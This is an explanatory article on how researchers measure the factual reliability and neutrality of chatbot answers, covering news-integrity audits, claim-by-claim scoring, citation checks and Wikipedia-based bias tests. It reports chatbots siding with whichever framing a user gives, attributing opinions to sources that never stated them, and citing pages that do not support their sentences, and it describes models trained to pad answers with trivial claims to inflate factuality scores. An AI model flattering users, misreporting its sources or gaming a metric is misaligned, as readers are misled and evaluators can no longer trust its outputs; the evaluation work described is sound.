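# How the factual reliability and neutrality of language model outputs are measured

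## What the evaluations measure and where their standards come from

People now ask language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot questions about news, politics and history that they once took to newspapers and encyclopedias. According to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), about 10% of Americans get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, and about half of the adults who do so report seeing information there that they believed was wrong. To test the outputs, researchers collect a model's answers and have people or other models judge them against written rules, many of which come from newsrooms or Wikipedia. Some tests measure factual reliability, meaning how far the claims in an output are true and checkable, and others measure neutrality, meaning how fairly the output treats the sides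 of a dispute.

In 2025 the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada asked Microsoft's Copilot how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Copilot replied that the United States was charging tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners, and that the calculation took into account subsidies, taxes on goods and services, and restrictive regulations. Radio-Canada's evaluator objected that Copilot had presented the White House's account as fact, although several economists had refuted it. The case appears in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of faults that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, drew from a study of more than 3,000 answers.

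An editor could ask whether the claims in Copilot's answer are true, whether its sources support them and deserve trust, whether it is fair to the sides, and whether it includes the right things. The content matched what the White House claimed, but if the economists are right, it did not correctly explain how the rates came about. The White House is a good source on its own position, but it is an interested party on whether that position is correct. The main fault was the missing attribution, because giving one party's account without attribution favours that party. The answer also left out the economists' objection, so a reader had little chance of noticing the bias.

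Other answers to the same tariff question contained narrower errors. Gemini said that tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT called Trump's methods simplistic and even flawed, and attributed that opinion to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Copilot's reply to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT didn't mention the calculation, but said that Britain had escaped EU tariffs because of Brexit.

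### The terms, as Wikipedia's editors define them

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have written rules for most of what these evaluations measure, and many evaluations borrow their vocabulary. Under Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines, all users should normally follow policies, while guidelines allow occasional exceptions and give way if they conflict with a policy. Both record a consensus among editors, and no outside authority issues them.

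Verifiability means that a reader can check a claim against a published reliable source. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, editors may not add a claim until a reliable source has published it, even if they are certain it is true. An older version was blunter: "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". The source must also support the claim directly, so editors may not combine several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Reliable sources are those with a reputation for checking facts, and editors keep a public record, the perennial sources list, of how far they trust the outlets they argue about most. The policy therefore covers only whether a claim can be checked, and relies on the sources for whether it is true.

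Neutral point of view is the policy of fairly representing all the majority and significant minority views that reliable sources have published, roughly in proportion to their prominence. Where sources disagree, editors attribute each position to whoever holds it. The article must be neutral even if the sources it summarises are not.

The proportion required by that definition is called due weight. The space an article gives a view or fact should match its treatment in reliable sources, regardless of how popular it is with the public. Wikipedia's article on the Earth therefore leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth. The rule did not always require proportion. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, quotes the version he drafted in January 2002, which required editors to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and never imply that one of them was correct. The change matters for testing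 because an article that gives a minority view two lines can pass the current rule but might well fail the old one.

Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, a subject is presumed to merit an article if reliable sources independent of it have given it significant coverage, meaning they discuss it directly and in detail. A book-length history of IBM is significant coverage of IBM, but a newspaper's passing remark that Bill Clinton once played in a school jazz band called Three Blind Mice is not significant coverage of the band. Meeting this test doesn't guarantee an article, and editors settle doubtful cases in deletion discussions. Notability doesn't determine what goes inside an article, which is a matter of due weight, so "did it choose the right things?" has to be asked separately about subjects and contents.

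### How the qualities come apart

An output can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. When asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, ChatGPT said a reporter at the Finnish broadcaster Yle had written that Orbán had weakened judicial independence. The claim about Orbán may well be true, but the cited article does not discuss it.

An answer can also be unbalanced even when its source is good. Copilot based an answer about Chinese exports on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views, but reported only one of the views. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* states more generally that one-sided framing or selective evidence can slant a response even when every individual fact is correct.

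An answer can be neutral and still be wrong. In an answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. It accurately cited a reputable source, a CBC story from 2023, but the story was out of date. Sweden had joined in 2024, and the alliance had 32 members.

Source quality and accuracy also diverge in aggregate results. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test built by the evaluation company Forum AI, scored four models on political and current-events questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score for source quality, 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9% of its responses were free of false claims. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, scored 74.3 for source quality, and 91.1% of its responses were free of false claims. The source score depends on the type of source a model cites (scholarly, journalistic, commercial and so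 on) and on whether a state controls the outlet. It does not measure whether the source supports the sentence citing it, so a model can score well by citing an excellent newspaper even if it misreports what the newspaper said.

### The parts of an evaluation

NewsBench has the same parts as most evaluations, starting with a set of prompts, of which it has 3,135. About 1,500 come from places such as Reddit where people discuss politics, and keep their original phrasing. Experts wrote another 750 to provoke rare failures, and 885 synthetic prompts cover what the others miss. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), who describe Forum AI's general method in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, keep the prompts secret so that developers cannot tune a model to them.

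A model's outputs depend on its settings, including whether it can search the web. Wilde and colleagues gave all four models the same instructions and made search available to each.

An editorial standard is a set of written rules, with examples, that raters use to judge an output. Forum AI derived its rules from interviews with senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals, who explained their reasoning about actual model responses. Forum AI concluded from these interviews that neutrality has to be judged from the prompt and the response together. If a user asks for the case in favour of a policy, a one-sided answer gives them what they wanted, and a refusal is a failure. If the prompt contains a false premise, the answer should correct it without favouring the opposite side.

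Gold labels are the answers that count as correct when researchers score a model or a judge. For NewsBench, at least two specialists labelled each test item independently, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Researchers usually report how often such raters agree, commonly as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. But Goldfarb and colleagues concede that expert consensus is not the same as objective truth, and leave open whether another equally qualified panel would have produced different labels.

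The last part of an evaluation is the judge, which can be human or automated. In the study behind the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters marked the answers. Forum AI considers that too expensive for continuous testing, so it uses automated judges, which are language models instructed to apply the standard. Its engineers adjust those instructions until the judge reproduces the experts' labels. They leave the standard unchanged, because changing it could make the labels drift toward whatever is easy for the judge.

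Evaluators must also decide how to combine the verdicts into a score, and their choice can change a ranking. In NewsBench, a response fails on factuality if it contains at least one false claim. Grok 4.3 did worst on this measure, with 42.9% of its responses failing, compared with 41.1% of Claude's. But Claude did worst when measured by the average share of claims in a response that were false, at 4.30% compared with Grok's 3.62%. Grok's responses contained more claims on average, 19 to Claude's 17, so each had more chances to include a false one.

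### What the model has to do

In a classification task, the model receives a text, such as a sentence from an encyclopedia article, and returns a label like "biased" or "neutral". Scoring is simple because each text has one gold label. But a model that can detect bias in existing text may still write biased text itself.

In a rewriting task, the model must repair a faulty text. The judge checks whether the fault is gone and whether the repair dropped or added anything else. Writing a whole article involves all four of the editor's questions at once, including what the article should contain, and is the hardest task to judge because many different articles would be acceptable.

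Question-answering tests are the closest to ordinary use. Each broadcaster in the EBU study put the same 30 core questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and the Stanford article describes a similar audit in which six chatbots answered questions about emerging news. Questions about recent events are a hard test of whether a model is up to date, but their correct answers become outdated, so researchers have to keep replacing the questions or record the date of each response.

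Comparison tasks come in two kinds. In one, a judge sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. In the other, a researcher sends two mirrored requests and checks whether the model treated them alike. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a mirrored pair of prompts, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT sided with whichever framing the prompt used. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements and endorsed neither. ChatGPT's two answers would look like opposite political biases if read separately, but comparing them shows that the model was following the user.

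### Precision, recall and F1

When gold labels exist, researchers usually report three numbers. Suppose editors have labelled 20 sentences as biased and 80 as neutral, and a model has to find the biased ones. It flags 25.

| | Biased (gold label) | Neutral (gold label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the sentence | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Model passes the sentence | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

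Precision is the share of flagged items that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the items it should have flagged that it did flag: 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a model can't score well by flagging almost everything or almost nothing. A model that flagged all 100 sentences would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, but F1 is only 0.33. Accuracy is even easier to inflate, because a model that flagged nothing would classify 80 of the 100 sentences correctly without finding any bias.

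To interpret a published F1 score, readers need to know which class it covers or how it was averaged across classes. The 0.67 above is for the biased sentences. On the same 100 decisions, the model has an F1 of 0.90 for the neutral sentences, because the more common class is easier to recognise. The plain mean of the two scores, called the macro average, is 0.78, and the mean weighted by the number of sentences in each class is 0.86. Wilde and colleagues report both averages. In their test set for checking claims, they deliberately made a fifth of the claims unsupported, although such claims are much rarer in ordinary answers.

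### Five candidate standards

These calculations leave open who should write the gold labels. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition or measure. Researchers have used five different standards. The first and most direct is evidence, which means checking a claim against documents, data or search results. The second is the judgment of Wikipedia editors, and some tests count an output as right when it matches what the editors decided. The third is the judgment of professional experts, mainly journalists and analysts, who write rules based on their own practice and use them to label examples. The fourth is equal treatment, which requires a model to serve opposing requests equally well but doesn't require a verdict on the dispute itself. The fifth is approval from both sides,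 which counts an answer as neutral if people who disagree about the issue both accept it as fair.

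## Measuring reliability by checking claims against evidence

The main argument for using evidence as the standard is that people can agree on what a source says, such as a White House web page, even if they disagree about whether to trust it. Raters who only have to decide whether a passage supports a claim don't have to judge who is trustworthy or what would be fair to each side, so raters with opposite politics ought to reach the same verdict. Anyone who doubts the verdict can read the passage and repeat the check, which is much harder to do with an overall quality score.

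Researchers at Google turned this idea into guidelines for raters. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where s is the statement and P is the passage offered as its source. For example, if a passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968, the statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, even though the rater has to do a subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't ask raters whether the source is good or whether the statement is true in any absolute sense, so evaluators who care about those things have to measure them separately.

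Raters seem to agree on this narrower question. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) gave three people the same 50 claims and search results. All three chose the same label for 82% of the claims, and two of the three did for another 14%. The claims came from biographies, answers about history, continuations of non-fiction books and similar texts, so agreement could well be lower on current political disputes.

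### Turning an answer into a list of verdicts

A long answer is usually only partly right, so a single verdict on all of it is not very useful. Factuality tests such as NewsBench's therefore judge each claim separately. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Jensen Huang, the most inspiring executive in technology, founded Nvidia in 1993 in California. It makes graphics chips." An evaluator, now usually an automated judge, would take four steps.

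1. Split the text into single claims that make sense on their own. "It makes graphics chips" becomes "Nvidia makes graphics chips".
2. Drop whatever nobody could check. That Huang is the most inspiring executive in technology is an opinion, so it goes. Advice, fiction and hypothetical examples go too.
3. Retrieve evidence for each remaining claim, either from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or by typing the claim into a search engine and keeping the top results.
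4. Label each claim. In Song and colleagues' scheme, a claim is supported if the evidence backs every part of it (here the founder, the year and the place) and refuted if the evidence contradicts any part. It is undecided if the evidence doesn't cover some part, or if the sources conflict.

In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues established the basic method. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split the biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked each one against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse to score, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A system's FActScore is the average share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, excluding requests it declined. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could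 search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

Those models are out of date, but the procedure has lasted, partly because Min and colleagues also automated it. Human checking cost about $4 per biography. The automated version retrieved Wikipedia passages and had a language model judge each fact, and for each system the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. It was less dependable on individual facts, and the overall scores were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

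FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because they roughly satisfy all three assumptions. Later researchers wanted to test other kinds of writing, where the assumptions are less likely to hold.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It also added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted many claims that were not worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". It also produced four overlapping claims from a description of Longwood House, a museum about Napoleon, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Song and colleagues built VeriScore to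 extract only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. In 360 comparisons of the two methods' lists of claims, their annotators preferred SAFE's only 26 times.

The share of supported facts has an obvious weakness as a score, since a model can raise it by writing less. SAFE's remedy, which VeriScore adopted, is to set a target number of facts, K. If a response contains C claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

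$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Song and colleagues set K for each kind of prompt at the median number of claims in all the models' responses. If K is 30, a response with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.50 and a score of 0.60. A response with three claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.10, so it scores 0.18.

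VeriScore is still used, for example as the main metric in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), now with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version that merges the separate stages. Most other recent work tries to fix the first step, splitting the text into claims.

### How much the splitting matters

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner and colleagues (2024) rescored the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 models, changing only how they split the sentences into claims. The FActScores changed, and the number of usable claims changed even more. Depending on the method, an average biography yielded from 20 to 42 claims that its own sentences supported. One method turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", which is unlikely to appear in Wikipedia. Two published scores are therefore comparable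 only if both teams split the text in the same way.

Some statements can't be split into smaller claims without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. An evaluator can easily confirm that Congress impeached Johnson, but the sentence is about the precedent, and that claim can't be split further.

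Counting every claim equally also makes the score easy to inflate. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Models trained for the paper to write obvious or repetitive text scored over 80% while conveying almost no information. The paper's solution, which researchers can add to FActScore and similar metrics, removes any claim that another claim already implies, then favours claims that would be more surprising to someone who knew only what is true of nearly everyone.

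Other researchers have gone back to checking whole sentences. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests the long reports that deep research agents write, counts a sentence as supported only if every part of it is. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) maps which people, places and things a sentence connects. It checks the sentence whole if the map is compact, and checks the connections one at a time if the map is long or falls into separate pieces.

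Checking whole sentences avoids errors in splitting them into claims, but it brings back the problem that Min and colleagues set out to solve, because a sentence with five correct facts and one wrong one fails just like a sentence that is wrong throughout. Probably no unit size is neutral, since small units suit dense biography, larger ones suit argument, and most long answers contain both kinds of writing.

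### Claims that the evidence cannot settle

Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from model responses, using Google search results as evidence. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left the remaining 42% undecided. The measured reliability depends heavily on how evaluators treat the undecided claims. It is 55% if they count those claims as failures, but 95% (176 of 185) if they leave them out. Song and colleagues chose the stricter option, merging contradicted and undecided claims into one "unsupported" label.

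LLMPEDIA has the same gap on a much larger scale. It is an online encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that language models wrote from memory. Saeed and Razniewski describe the public site in *LLMPEDIA* (2026) and the method in a companion paper, *LLMpedia* (2026). GPT-5-mini wrote an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects linked from it, and so on until there were about a million. Llama and DeepSeek models wrote two smaller sets.

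An automated judge checked up to ten claims from each sampled article against Wikipedia's article on the subject or pages from 133 vetted websites. The system searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that an article's wording couldn't bias the search towards pages that agreed with it. In a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles, 567 were on subjects that Wikipedia covers. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims checked in those articles, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. Excluding the undecided claims, the share supported was 97.1%.

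The 68.4% figure therefore applies only to subjects well known enough to have a Wikipedia article. The vetted websites had usable evidence on 779 of the 1,000 subjects and supported 56.5% of the claims about those 779.

Whether a claim is undecided depends on the evidence used to check it. For example, in LLMPEDIA's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left the other six undecided, but the vetted websites supported five of those six. Much of the undecided 30.5% may well be true.

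Claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes may still be false. Saeed and Razniewski followed links between the articles, starting from Vannevar Bush. Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims one link away and 56% six links away, but the share refuted never rose above 2%. They conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about remote subjects, and that there is just less evidence to check the claims against. Their data do not support so strong a conclusion, because if a model invents a detail about an obscure person, there is unlikely to be a page that contradicts it. Invented details would therefore mostly be left undecided too. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention.

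Missing evidence sometimes counts against a claim. When Perplexity listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, Min and colleagues counted the claim as an error because her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. That inference is reasonable for the cast of a famous film, which Wikipedia is likely to cover more fully than it would a village council.

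### Checking citations

If an answer cites its sources, evaluators can check each statement against the cited page instead of searching for evidence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) combines Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test with Wikipedia's idea of verifiability to define two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

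Suppose an answer makes 10 statements. Eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their statements. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The two statements without citations lower recall but do not affect precision.

When a sentence cites several pages, each page may support only part of it. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each claim. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct because the two pages together support the whole sentence. They also expect a citation for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

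In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had annotators judge four search-based chatbots on 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The more useful people found the answers, the less accurate the citations tended to be. The researchers suspect this is because a system that copies sentences from a page will cite the page accurately, whether or not the sentences answer the question.

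The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reversed the task by giving chatbots a passage and asking where it came from. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar reported the results in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. They picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and chose an excerpt from each article for which a Google search returned the original in the first three results. They asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The graders didn't have to judge whether a passage supported a claim, because the right answers were known in advance.

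The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts and expressed doubt only 15 times. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. Grok 3 cited URLs that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers.

Few people use chatbots to trace excerpts, and the Tow Center ran each query only once, so these percentages aren't error rates for everyday questions. But the tools named a wrong source more often than they said they hadn't found the right one, and a test of whether claims are supported could easily miss this fault.

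Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested newer models on longer work. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and had each one search the web and write a report with citations. A program paired every cited sentence with its source, and the evaluators scored each pair three times: whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Automated judges gave the last two scores. A selection of the results:

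| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Broken links seem to be much less of a problem than in the Tow Center's test, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly. Unsupported sentences remain a problem, and they are harder for a reader to notice. Citations in a GPT-5.4 report nearly always lead to a page on the right subject, but about half the time that page does not support the sentence.

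The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports each sentence. A sentence fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain, so the sentences in the 23% of Opus 4.5's pairs that failed may still be true. The pairing rule may also lower the scores, because the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation wasn't meant to support. The researchers calibrated the judge for this column on only 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

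They also varied how many tool calls (individual searches or page visits) the agents could make, using two models. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited sentences that the pages supported fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models become overloaded and mix up facts from different pages, which is plausible. But if the agents also wrote longer passages between citations when they had more material, the pairing rule could account for some of the drop.

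### What a supported claim can still get wrong

A claim can pass the "according to" test even if its source is unreliable or outdated. Copilot's outdated answer about NATO's size, for example, would pass because it matched the CBC article it cited.

One response is to give each claim two verdicts. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of deep research reports, instructs an automated judge to decide first whether the cited source alone supports the claim, and then whether the claim is true given all the available evidence. The NATO answer would pass the first check but fail the second, provided the other evidence was current.

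Checking claims against evidence still requires a judgment about which sources to trust. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) examines research agents that reach false conclusions because they read misleading documents. A report based on such documents could cite them flawlessly and still be wrong. To separate real documents from fabricated ones, the researchers had a judge search for each document's central claim and accept it if "established real-world sources" corroborated it, but someone must decide which sources are established. Min and colleagues acknowledged this dependence by defining a fact's truth relative to a source that users already trust. Even Wikipedia was occasionally unreliable, and one of the 30 Perplexity errors they examined came from an article that contradicted itself about how many awards a film had won.

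The strongest version of the argument holds for judging whether a passage supports a claim. It holds for judging whether the claim is true only where everyone already trusts the same sources, as they usually do for a footballer's date of birth but often don't for the effects of a tariff.

Claim-checking also assesses only what the model wrote, so it misses omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that contains few if any factual errors. It describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. A metric with a target number of facts, such as VeriScore, would penalise the biography for being short, but adding a paragraph about her clothes would raise the score just as well as adding the missing explanation.

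Checking claims against evidence also misses slant, so articles slanted in opposite directions can get nearly the same score. Saeed and Razniewski had models write about contested subjects in left-leaning, conservative and scientifically neutral personas. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 tokens (roughly, words) than the conservative articles, which had more about development. Yet when the model and topic were the same, factual precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between personas.

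## Taking Wikipedia editors' decisions as the standard

Wikipedia's editors spend much of their time fixing slanted wording, which claim-checking misses. When an editor deletes "unfortunately" from a sentence because it favors one side, the page history keeps the old sentence, the new one and usually the editor's reason. Researchers can use the two sentences as a gold-labeled pair, with the old one labeled biased and the new one neutral. They can also ask a model to write a whole article from scratch and compare it with one that editors have approved.

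One reason to defer to Wikipedia's editors is that anyone can read their rules, and people with opposing views have argued over those rules for more than two decades. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the article on clean coal technology, which went through 142 rewrites of 39 facts in three years.

There is some evidence that arguments between editors improve articles. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025; NPOV stands for neutral point of view) reviews studies of how articles on US politics develop. The studies found that slanted articles attract editors who lean the other way, the most biased contributors tend to drop out, and the text becomes more moderate. Politically mixed groups of editors also produce better articles. Four of the paper's five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation,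 which hosts Wikipedia, but the studies they cite are mostly by outsiders. If the studies are right, wording that has lasted for years has probably survived objections from editors with different political views, a test that the judgments of hired raters usually haven't faced.

Another advantage of editors' decisions is that millions of them already exist. Kaffee and Johnson (2024) point out in *Evaluations Using Wikipedia without Data Contamination* that a test built from existing edits and discussions needs no extra human labour.

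Wikimedia researchers want such tests for another reason. In *Wikimedia data for AI*, Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) complain that AI developers train on Wikipedia and build benchmarks from it, but that almost all of those benchmarks serve readers. The best known, SQuAD, tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage. An editor would rather know whether a model can spot a sentence that needs a citation, or summarise a dispute without taking sides. Meta tested its Llama 3 models in eight areas, including maths, code and reading comprehension, but Johnson, Kaffee and Redi argue that the results show only incidentally how well the models would apply Wikipedia's policies. They also think developers would benefit from serving editors better, because a model that obeys the rule against original research doesn't make things up.

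Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that model output often breaks the neutrality policy by sounding promotional, and that some of the sources it cites are junk commercial sites.

### Turning edits into labels

The standard collection of such edits is the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which Reid Pryzant and colleagues published in 2020. They started with 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 and kept those where the editor had given neutrality as the reason. Automatic rules then discarded revisions that were very short or very long, or that changed only grammar or formatting. A program matched each old sentence with its replacement by measuring how much their wording overlapped. Pryzant's team checked the results and found that 94.4% of the changes were about bias.

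In one pair, the original caption credits a photograph of the piano maker Henry Steinway to "the noted photographer Mathew Brady", and the editor's correction drops "noted". The corpus covers three kinds of biased wording:

- Framing bias uses loaded words, such as "pilfered from" where "based on" would do.
- Epistemological bias makes a claim sound more or less believable than it should.
- Demographic bias relies on a stereotype, for instance that all programmers are men.

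These are all faults of tone, which a rater can often judge from the sentence alone. The corpus doesn't cover due weight, because nobody can tell from one sentence whether an article gives a minority view too much space. Johnson, Liou and colleagues consider due weight as important as tone, but say that most quantitative research measures only tone because the tools for it are better. In their 2024 review, Johnson, Kaffee and Redi listed no benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if an existing article is fairly balanced.

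### Recognising biased sentences

Ashkinaze and colleagues used the corpus to test whether general-purpose models could apply the neutrality policy without special training. They drew 300 sentences, half of them originals that editors had flagged and half corrected versions, and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium to label each one "biased" or "neutral".

The prompts differed in how they defined neutrality and in whether they included ten examples of editors' decisions on the same broad topic. Some gave no definition, some quoted the main points of Wikipedia's policy, and some gave a version narrowed to the kinds of wording in the corpus. Running the six resulting prompts on three models produced 5,358 usable answers. Guessing would score 50%.

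| Model | No definition | No definition, examples | Policy | Policy, examples | Narrowed policy | Narrowed policy, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | 53% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Mistral Medium | 57% | 61% | 60% | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 61% | 63% | 59% | 61% | 60% |

Accuracy averaged 58%. The differences between prompts, including those with and without the policy, were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 reached 64% when Ashkinaze and colleagues had it reason step by step from 20 worked examples, and 61% when they had it write its own instructions.

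The models relied heavily on strongly worded adjectives. They easily caught a sentence praising a novel's "brilliant" demonstration of an idea. But they also flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, although the sentence correctly attributed that opinion to the advertisement. The biased sentences they missed tended to have no such word. One was a statement that a bill protects Americans against discrimination based on their genetic information. A reader who sees only that sentence might also struggle to tell what the editor objected to.

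The low scores could reflect weak models or labels that nobody could predict from the sentence alone, and there is evidence for both. GPT-3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased when it had no examples, while Mistral Medium tended to answer "neutral". Both saw the same sentences, so the difference must come from the models. As for the labels, people in an earlier experiment on Wikipedia edits identified the biased word only 37% of the time. Simple mislabelling probably matters less. When Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly relabelled 5.6% of the biased sentences, to match the corpus's known error rate, average accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.4%.

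All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the 58% shouldn't be read as a limit on what AI can do. A current model would probably beat 64% on the same task, but is unlikely to get close to 100%, because the sentence alone shows little of what went into each decision. More recent work has mostly used such edits for a different purpose. *WETBench* (2025), which extends the corpus to Portuguese, Vietnamese and English paragraphs, and *TSM-Bench* (2026) both have models neutralise Wikipedia text to test whether software can detect that an AI wrote the result.

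### Rewriting biased sentences

Models do better when someone tells them that a sentence is biased and asks them to fix it. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave GPT-4 200 biased sentences and compared its corrections with the editors'. If A is the set of words that the model removed and B the set that the editor removed, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

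Suppose the editor deleted only "unfortunately", and the model deleted that word and three others. The model's recall is 1 out of 1, or 100%, and its precision is 1 out of 4, or 25%.

GPT-4's average recall was 79%, so it usually found the words the editor had objected to, but its average precision was only 37%. Editors mostly fixed bias by cutting. They removed 2.4 words and added 1.4 on average (not counting common words such as "the"), while GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0. Many of GPT-4's additions were needless hedges, such as advice to check the documentation in a sentence about which operating systems supported a feature.

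The instructions mattered more here than they had for detection. When GPT-4 critiqued the sentence and then revised it freely, recall was 89% and precision 29%. When it was instructed to rewrite the sentence directly and change as few words as possible, recall fell to 67% and precision rose to 47%. An editor who has to check every change might well prefer the second approach, even though it misses more.

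An editor's correction can be less neutral than a model's. One sentence said that a clinic offering naturopathy, acupuncture and herbal medicine "can treat" many health conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which if anything makes the claim stronger. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in another. Both are closer to the policy against stating contested claims as facts, but the scoring penalises any departure from the editor's choice. Similarly, in detection, a model that called the editor's version biased would get no credit.

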